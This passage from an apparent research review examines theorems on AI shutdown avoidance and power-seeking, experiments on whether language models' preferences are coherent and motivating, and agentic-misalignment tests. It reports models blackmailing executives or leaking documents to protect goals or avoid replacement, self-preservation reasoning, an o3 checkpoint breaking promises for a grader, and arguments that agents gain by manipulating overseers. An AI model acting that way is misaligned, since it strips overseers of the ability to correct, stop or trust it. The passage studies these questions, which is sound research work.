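| Rewards | Orders that avoid shutdown if it pays once | Orders that avoid shutdown if it pays for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 40 | 18 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 24 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| −1, −2, −3, −4 | 0 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

In the last row, staying on gives a reward of −10 or lower and shutting down gives −4 or higher, so an agent that receives the shutdown reward only once always shuts down. Krakovna and Kramar exclude this case by assuming that rewards are not negative. An analyst who wants to apply their theorem to a real system would have to justify that assumption and the decision to count the shutdown reward only once.

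### Which assumptions carry the result?

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are not negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new situation.

The discount factor determines how many rooms count towards n. At 0.9, a room the agent can stay in forever has V above 1 only if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. At 0.99, the limit is 459 steps. A system that heavily discounts the future may therefore have few rooms to weigh against shutdown.

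The last assumption allows the rewards to be rearranged. If developers include shutdown requests in training, the reward for shutting down affects which training actions are best. Swapping it with another reward may then produce a reward function that no longer fits the training data. In that case, the theorem would have to be proved again for a smaller set of rearrangements, with a smaller n or possibly none.

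Choosing the goal at random turns a count of goals into a probability. Suppose all 24 orders of 1, 2, 3 and 40 in the earlier example fit the training data. If each is equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 75%. If training instead puts 90% of the probability on the 6 orders for which shutdown is best, or 15% on each, the agent avoids shutdown with probability 10%, even though 18 of the 24 compatible goals still favour avoiding it. Training could equally well put 99% of the probability on those 18, and the agent would then avoid shutdown with probability 99%.

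In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal probability. He gives the example of someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time and could walk away, steal it, kill it or frighten children with it. If every reward function that fits their past were equally likely, each bad option added to the list would lower the chance that they walk away. But a person who has learned not to steal will probably not steal an albino snake either. Thorstad argues that modern networks also learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases.

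The CoinRun experiment supports his objection to treating all training-compatible goals as equally likely. By Krakovna and Kramar's definition, the training-compatible set includes functions that assign any rewards at all to levels with the coin in a new place. An agent with a goal drawn uniformly at random from this set would have no particular reason to run right on those levels, but the real agent did so consistently. The experiment also shows that generalisation can favour the wrong goal. Rejecting equal probabilities removes the reason to expect 75% avoidance, but it doesn't show that the right figure is lower. To show that, we would need to know how training on one set of situations affects behaviour in another.

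### From useful to catastrophic

In his dissertation, Turner predicted that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This goes far beyond avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
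- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may turn down something that would help with one of them. So to get from the first claim to the third, we need premises about everything the agent values and how much it values each thing.

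Misalignment alone does not support the third claim, because a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it. Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme errors in systems that understand morality well. He asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

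This is weak evidence about how a model would act. A system can know what people want without being guided by it, as Turner also points out in his dissertation. The late o3 checkpoint's broken promises are an example, but they were small dishonest acts in a test, so they do not support the catastrophic claim either.

Thorstad has three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem in this argument. One is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would make a system harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but that tendency is no reason to think the system would try.

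His next objection uses Dreamland, a large set of connected states in which the agent only counts sheep. Suppose we keep the three rooms from the earlier example but replace the shutdown state with nine Dreamland states. If the twelve rewards are all different, the highest is in Dreamland in 9/12 of the possible orderings. An agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time will therefore go to Dreamland in three quarters of cases, whereas in the earlier example it avoided shutdown in three quarters of cases.

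If we accept this count, we can easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would regard all nine states as more or less the same, the number of states matters little, and the original argument from counting states is weaker too. The second possibility is more damaging, because the result then depends on how the analyst divides the world into states. Shutdown is a single state in the model, but the world can go on in many different ways after a real shutdown, and a system might care which.

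Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He gives the example of helping an old lady across the street. Most rearrangements of his values favour robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, but he argues that this doesn't make him lucky to have the values he has. The number of harmful rearrangements would matter only if the agent could easily have acquired those values. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem also needs a link between how many sets of values favour an action and how likely an agent is to acquire one of them, and it supplies that link by assuming a random draw.

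The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts the idea of random desires for the sake of argument and still reaches weaker conclusions than Bostrom. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports that Gallow found an agent would be biased towards keeping its present desires and making choices that leave more choices for later, but not guaranteed to do either. Gallow did not find a similar bias towards survival, and concluded that we should not think an agent more likely than not to promote its own survival. As Thorstad notes, Gallow also argued that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

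### What holds when the goal is unknown

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of the original idea still holds given these criticisms. He assumes only that the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function over final outcomes, rather than a sum of discounted rewards. He represents ignorance about this function with a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally.

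An agent's power in a situation depends on the lotteries over outcomes that it could bring about from there. Suppose situation A offers every lottery that B offers and at least one more. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose A than B, because it can't do worse in A and for some utility functions it does better. If A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction, for example by providing more of an all-purpose resource, the agent is certain to choose A. It would also accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach A.

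Tarsney applies this to survival. If an agent that stays alive could do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, then staying alive removes no options and usually adds some. He calls this assumption an idealisation. It could fail if people react differently to an idle agent than to a destroyed one.

Most real choices close off some options while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others at probability 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

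| | Can rule out one outcome | Can make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The numbers are expected utilities, where an outcome has utility 1 if the agent likes it and 0 if it doesn't. An agent prefers the power to prevent an outcome if it is easy to please, and the power to promote one if it is hard to please. We can't predict which power it will choose without knowing which of these two kinds of agent is likely to result from training.

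This matters less if an agent could get enough power to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power is close to the best possible position for any utility maximiser. In a world where many strong agents hold each other in check, the result predicts much less, because seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet life.

Tarsney also notes that power in his sense need not come at anyone else's expense. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the choice of topping. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself, so we can't predict with certainty that it will seek power.

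These results give some support to the claim Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, at least for utility maximisers whose goals are unknown. They don't establish his catastrophic claim. Tarsney says he has no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and that it is unclear how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of those systems. But he adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

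### Preferences about a shutdown button

Other theorems, which came out of work on corrigible agents, place conditions on an agent's preferences instead of counting goals. Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a corrigible agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, repair its safety measures, preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it develops, and not deceive them. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who disputes the coherence theorems, later studied the narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

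Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will press the shutdown button if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent could reduce this to 2% or raise it to 60%. According to the theorem, as Thorstad presents it, the agent will reliably choose 2% if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed, and 60% if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed. It will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two. According to Clark, Thornley also showed that under mild further conditions, agents will often influence the chance of a press even when they must give up something they value to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more.

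The theorem applies to an agent that wants to win chess games and equally to one that wants to cure cancer. But it has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better lottery.
- It doesn't mind when probability moves between two lotteries to which it is indifferent.
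- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It is indifferent to whether it has tried to manipulate the button, as long as everything else is the same.

The last condition excludes an agent that is averse to tampering itself, whatever its consequences. A trained system might well have such an aversion, or simply a habit of leaving buttons alone. Thornley argued that it would be hard to train an agent to have this aversion reliably, but that argument is not part of the proof.

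Thorstad's main criticism is that the theorem doesn't describe what happens after someone asks the agent to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat the thing than not, but it prefers to drop it once he tells it to. Similarly, an AI system might prefer to continue its work until a person asks it to shut down. The request could change the system's beliefs, because it is evidence that something is going wrong, as in the off-switch game. It could also change the system's options, since preventing shutdown would now mean defying a request.

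This criticism shows how much depends on the sixth condition and on what the agent believes, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Thorstad remarks that his dog doesn't always obey him but will not eat him. Imperfect obedience is indeed very different from causing a catastrophe after an explicit warning. But we know a great deal about dogs, and we can't use the analogy to predict how a new kind of system will respond to a request to stop.

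The theorem's conditions don't include completeness, so it also suggests a design. An agent with a preferential gap between the pressed and unpressed outcomes has no reason to influence the button. Thornley and others therefore propose agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer collecting three coins in five steps to collecting two in the same number of steps, but have no preference between operating for five steps and operating for two.

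Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to be neutral about their lifespan. They rewarded the agents for collecting coins efficiently within whatever lifespan they had, and for making every available lifespan equally likely. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up a lot. In one of his examples, an agent can extend its life from two steps to five and so collect more coins. An ordinary agent does this, but a neutral one does it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely an ordinary trained system is to resist shutdown, which the theorem doesn't establish.

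### An argument for each goal separately

Clark tries to avoid both distributions over goals and counts of them. Take any goal that requires the agent to keep running for some time without anyone changing its objective. Let X be what the agent expects to achieve if nobody intervenes, v the probability that its overseers intervene, and L the expected loss to the goal if they do. The agent then expects to achieve

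X − vL.

If L is positive, this falls as v rises, so the agent would achieve more if its overseers were less likely to intervene. That holds for each goal of this kind separately, so objections about which goals are common or likely do not apply.

Because the argument is so general, its conclusion is weak, and the agent may still do best by complying. If X is 100, v is 5% and L is 80, the possibility of intervention lowers the agent's expected utility by 4. Reducing v to 1% by persuading its overseers to relax would gain it 3.2, so it would not try if the effort lowered its utility by 5. Clark describes the basic claim as nearly analytic, meaning that it almost follows from its own conditions, and accepts that it establishes an incentive and not a prediction.

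Clark's more original claim is that even an agent with good goals could gain by manipulating the few people who can override it. An agent that really aims at human welfare has no reason to get rid of humanity, since that would defeat its goal. But if its goal is the total welfare of 8 billion people, manipulating 1,000 overseers would lower that total by only about one part in 8 million, even if each overseer lost everything that made their life good. The loss would be much larger if everyone is worse off when nobody can hold the system to account, and this calculation would not apply if the goal forbids manipulation outright.

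The argument still depends on the agent's motive and its beliefs about itself. Clark assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which excludes agents with the incomplete preferences that Thornley recommends. The agent must also hold its goal as "settled", meaning that it doesn't expect its overseers to know anything useful about the goal or to catch mistakes it would otherwise make.

Suppose instead that each intervention loses the agent work worth 80 but on average prevents errors that would have lost it 100. The agent then gains an average of 20 per intervention, so it does better with more oversight even if it is completely certain of its goal. Clark accepts that researchers disagree about how often AI systems treat their goals as settled, and that nobody has tested whether they treat their own competence this way.

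## Do language models' preferences work like a utility function?

Most theorems about shutdown and power-seeking apply to a system that maximises something, even if nobody knows what. The coherence axioms don't establish that a trained system must do this, but researchers can test whether a particular system does. With language models, they usually ask the model thousands of times which of two outcomes it would prefer, then check whether a utility function can account for the answers.

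### From choices to numbers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid strike. They showed the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to answer with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They usually repeated each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would seem indifferent between all outcomes.

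This gives a percentage for each pair. To turn the percentages into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, a statistical formula that treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the two means are equal, the probability is 50%. It approaches 100% as the mean for x rises above the mean for y.

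Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the language model will choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If the model matched the first two predictions but chose the first over the third only half the time, no means and variances could fit all three of its percentages.

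The fit can fail because utility here depends only on the outcome, and the formula has just 1,000 numbers to account for choices across 124,750 possible pairs. Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function doesn't apply here, because his construction let utility depend on the system's own actions.

Preferential gaps, one kind of incoherence, are hard to detect with this method. A model with a gap between two outcomes, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, still has to pick a letter, and if it picks each half the time, it looks indifferent. Adding a dollar to the egg, as in Thornley's example, would help to distinguish a gap from indifference.

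### Coherence and scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, measuring capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models had fewer circular preferences and chose more decisively, which the researchers treated as a sign of completeness. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in 25%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

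A consistent ranking is not enough to make a system an expected utility maximiser, so the researchers also asked models about gambles. They compared the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, with the average utility of the two outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

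Mazeika and colleagues also tested for instrumental goals, using 20 scenarios in which two starting states led to a good or bad result with different probabilities. Larger models' utilities for the starting states more closely matched how good the likely results were. The match was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. The researchers took this as evidence that models value some outcomes as means to others. But a model might also rate hard work highly just because people do.

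The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the networks contain information about the ranking, but not that they use it to plan.

The choices did not fit every part of the standard theory. Many results about shutdown assume a fixed discount factor, which reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each step of delay. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after up to 60 months, GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve instead. The fit tended to be closer for more capable models.

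Hyperbolic discounting can make preferences change as time passes. Suppose an agent values $A in n months at A/(1 + 0.1n). It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which is worth $923 to it. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth $455 and $480, so it prefers to wait for the $1,200. Once the year has passed, it will prefer the $1,000 again, whereas an agent with a fixed discount factor would not change its mind.

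Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates. They found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. The researchers noted that this did not show that the models resist such changes, and that showing this would require testing the models' behaviour.

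The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were stable when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, or relabelled the options. None of these changes alters the outcomes described in the questions.

### Making one option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed the outcomes themselves. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A, its preferences are circular.

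The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property, such as how deep a recession is. This produced seven-step "ladders" with the original statement in the middle. They had GPT-5.5 check the order of the steps, and kept 100 ladders. They compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each.

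Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gave seven percentages, which should never fall as the ladder statement improves. The sequence 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75, 90 passes this test, but it would fail if the fifth number were 48.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of sequences passed. The models could generally tell which steps were better, since the tested configurations chose the better of two steps from the same ladder 97.3% of the time on average when comparing them directly.

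Larger models did not consistently do better, as the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped all three and slightly helped Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Super, but GLM-4.5-Hybrid's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

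The test is strict because a single small dip makes a whole sequence fail. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only 61% of sequences would pass. The average result is therefore compatible with preferences that usually respond correctly to an improvement. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a statement's position on its ladder helped predict choices they had held back. Their predictions scored 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the positions, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%.

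The test is lenient in one respect, because a sequence that never changes also passes. A model that always chose the comparison statement would score 100% without responding to any improvement. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically clear trend, the lowest share of any configuration. Flat sequences can be reasonable, since saving a life may be better than every version of some minor benefit, but they make the pass rate a poor way to rank models by coherence.

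These results are consistent with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. If a model's rate of choosing a statement falls from 90% to 80% when the statement improves, the model still prefers it to the alternative, so there is no cycle. A fitted utility function can therefore describe the broad ranking well and still mispredict how the model will respond to a small improvement.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a prize

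In these experiments, the models mostly just stated which outcome they preferred. A utility maximiser would also act to bring that outcome about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models do better work when doing so would lead to an outcome they rank highly.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. For each model, they fitted separate utilities for saving people of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people from different countries, and enacting different political policies. The utilities predicted the models' choices on pairs of outcomes that weren't used for fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and never below 88.9% for any model and type of outcome. In Qwen3.6 Plus's animal ranking, saving 60 humans came first and saving one cockroach came last.

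The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompt had two versions, identical except that one named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other named one from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the outcomes.

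In 8,400 comparisons, the pieces written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The rate ranged from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant abstracts. The preferred outcome had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

This could have happened because the models could not vary the quality of their work, or because the judges could not detect the difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tested other changes to the prompt on the same tasks:

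| Change to the prompt | Comparisons won | Combinations with a reliable gain |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| An added request to make a great effort | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could therefore do better work, and the judges could recognise it. Asking for effort lengthened essays by an average of 17 words and incident reports by 66, while a preferred outcome lengthened them by 0.3 and 1.6 words respectively.

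The accuracy of 94.4% shows that a single ranking, fitted to a model's answers to some questions about outcomes, predicts its answers to others, but not that the model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. The chess robot disables its off switch because it chooses its actions by how many games they will win. A model that only answers "A" when A is winning more games may have no reason to disable its own. Applying a theorem about power-seeking to the fitted utilities assumes that the model acts on its ranking. Zhou and Ackerman looked for that connection in the writing experiment and did not find it.

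The models could have written better essays, because asking them for effort improved on the plain prompt. Yet the essays they wrote when offered a preferred outcome won only 48.6% of comparisons against essays from that plain prompt. Larger differences in utility did not reliably produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing made no clear difference. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5% when offered a less preferred one, and 57.3% when offered nothing.

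The experiment could still have missed a modest effect in a single model. More than half of the comparisons were ties, leaving an average of 138 decided comparisons for each combination of model and task. With so few decided comparisons and a correction for testing 28 combinations, preferred outcomes had to win about 64% of the time for an effect to count as reliable. The pooled result is stronger evidence because its confidence interval excludes an average win rate above 53.6%.

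Consequences did sometimes affect how well the models worked. When success would fund something harmful, their work beat work written with no outcome at stake only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed refusals. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this result may reflect a trained aversion rather than a general tendency to pursue preferred outcomes. Most of the low-ranked outcomes in the main experiment were still good, such as saving one person instead of 1,000, so that experiment provides less evidence about how models respond to bad outcomes.

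Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. They accept that other preferences might affect behaviour, and that they did not test the most advanced models. Preferences can also do harm without motivating a model if its job is to choose between options. If a charity let GPT-4o decide whom to help, ranking some nationalities above others would matter even if no prize could get GPT-4o to write better essays. Consistent with this, a study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

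*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a closer link between what models report and what they do. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings correlated with the judged quality of the work at 0.33 to 0.41. When offered two tasks and told to do one, a model tended to choose the one it had rated higher in a separate session.

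The correlation between motivation ratings and quality is weak evidence that motivation improves the work, because the task can affect both. A model asked to count to a billion may give a low rating and will also do the task badly. Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the same sentence to different tasks. Telling the models that a task was meaningless reliably made their work worse. Promising a $1,000 reward made them more likely to choose a task, but encouraging sentences did not consistently improve the work. Zhou and Ackerman similarly found that an attractive consequence affected choices more reliably than quality.

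### Ten answers to one question

Another way to look for a goal is to examine a model's mistakes. If it consistently pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

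Suppose a model answers a question ten times, choosing from options A, B, C and D, where A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the rest, and calculate its error by adding up the squared differences from the correct answer. A right answer then has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2.

If the model answers A four times and B six times, its average error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so bias² is (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72. The remaining 0.48 is variance, which is 40% of the error.

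| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues mainly based this calculation on probabilities, but found similar patterns when they used squared errors. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

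Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance.

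Averaging several answers reduced variance without changing bias. With ten answers, the variance was about a tenth as large. Averaging is of little use to an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file, because it can't go back and try again.

Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, penalties would be a poor safeguard, as in the earlier example of a system that took forbidden shortcuts at random.

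### Can a system with a goal make inconsistent errors?

Error-incoherence can rise because a model has improved. When all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same, as in three rows of the table, error-incoherence equals accuracy. If a model used to choose the wrong answer, B, every time and now chooses the right answer, A, four times in ten, its error-incoherence has risen from 0% to 40%. This may explain some of the rise on the hardest questions, where larger models are more often right. It doesn't explain the difference between longer and shorter answers to the same question, since their accuracy was similar.

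A system can also pursue a goal unreliably. A chess player who loses ten games in ten different ways was still trying to win all of them. In one of their own experiments, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what the target was before they learned to reach it reliably. Most of the larger networks' remaining error was variance, even though they had been trained to head for a definite target.

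Varied mistakes may serve a goal. A system that wanted a software project to fail might break the code in a different place each time to avoid suspicion. Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each piece of code passed, so their method would count much of this sabotage as variance. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle has high bias, but may simply have learned the wrong date.

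Variance between runs also reveals little about what happens within a run. A model might adopt a different goal each time it starts and pursue it consistently until it finishes. The results would then vary widely between runs, but the arguments about shutdown could apply to each run.

The choice of tasks matters too. Hägele and colleagues believed that the training objectives for their tasks matched developers' intentions reasonably well. They warn that where the two differ, errors caused by the objective could dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. The CoinRun agent failed consistently, since it kept running to the right. The late o3 checkpoint's dishonesty was also consistent. It broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks. If keeping the promise is the correct answer, only 13% of that error is variance.

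## Do trained systems protect their goals as predicted?

Fitted utilities and patterns of error are indirect evidence about what a system is trying to do. Researchers can also put a model in a situation that threatens a goal and see whether it resists shutdown or does harm to protect that goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. If it does, they still have to find out why.

These experiments test different claims depending on where the goal comes from. In some, researchers write a goal into the prompt and watch what the model does to protect it. This tests whether a system given this goal acts as predicted, but it can't show that training gave the model a goal of its own. In others, researchers assign no goal and look for signs of one that the model acquired in training.

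### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues published tests of what they called agentic misalignment. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) describes how the tests gave a language model a goal, such as serving American interests, and placed it in a simulated company. The model could protect its goal by blackmailing an executive or leaking confidential documents. Models from across the industry took such actions, apparently for the same reason that the chess robot disables its off switch.

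One version of the test complicates this explanation. The researchers assigned no goal and told the model that its replacement would have exactly the same goals. If the assigned goal had been the only cause of the original blackmail, there should have been much less of it here, but most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be a mistake. Others doubted that the replacement really shared their goals, or wrote that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

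In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. So blackmail doesn't inevitably result from giving a model a goal. But this progress doesn't show whether training removed a motive or only one way of acting on it.

### How much harm is a goal worth?

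A blackmail rate measures how often a model does harm but not what the harm depends on. Jaipersaud and Creager studied this in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model. They wrote 14 goals and 18 harms. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths, and the harms from sending an outsider an internal meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. They paired every goal with every harm to create 252 conflicts where the model could protect the goal only by doing the harm.

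The researchers first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms. They used its answers to give each goal an importance score and each harm a severity score. These scores matched the direction of the model's preference in 99% of goal pairs and 98% of harm pairs.

They then tested whether the scores predicted what the model would choose when a goal conflicted with a harm, using the formula

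log-odds of doing the harm = a + b × importance − c × severity,

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The formula implies that a more important goal adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the harm. Suppose one goal adds 2 more than another. Switching to it would raise the probability of doing a harm from 5% to 28%, or from 50% to 88% if the model was previously undecided.

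The formula explained 55.8% of the variation in conflicts that weren't used to fit it, compared with 23.4% for importance alone and 30.2% for severity alone. It did almost as well on goals it had not been fitted to, explaining 54.4%. Letting the effect of a goal's importance depend on the severity of the harm barely improved its predictions.

This supports the conditional claim, since the model did more harm to protect goals whose loss it considered worse. But many of the goals were about things it might value even if they hadn't been assigned. A model that sends a false warning to prevent 100 deaths may be protecting its assigned goal, or it may care about the 100 people. Researchers could compare these cases with ones where the same lives are at stake but nobody has assigned the model the goal of saving them, which would help separate the two explanations.

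The model's ratings also left a lot of the variation unexplained. When Jaipersaud and Creager fitted a separate effect freely for each goal and each harm, the explained variation rose to 81.0%. Some goals therefore consistently led to more or less harm than expected from their importance scores.

### From a choice to an action

Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's preferred outcomes did not act as incentives when it wrote essays. Jaipersaud and Creager found a much closer link between choice and action in a narrower test. Their model first chose between causing harm and refusing by giving a single letter, then issued one command to a simulated tool. In some runs, the researchers inserted the letter themselves. The model issued the harmful command 98.1% of the time after a letter that meant harm, compared with 3.4% after one that meant refusal.

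The link held even when the researchers had made the choice, so it may reflect more a tendency to stay consistent with an earlier answer than the strength of a preference. The command also required no effort, unlike writing a better essay.

Jaipersaud and Creager also presented the same 94 conflicts in several ways:

| How the model met the conflict | Rate of harm |
|---|---|
| Short story, answered with one letter | 37.5% |
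| Short story, answered with a sentence about what to do next | 47.8% |
| Short story, answered with a command to a tool | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, with the prompt stating that only the harmful action would save the goal | 45.3% |
| Simulated mailbox, with the relevant messages open but no such statement | 25.4% |
| Simulated mailbox, with the model having to find the messages | 2.8% |

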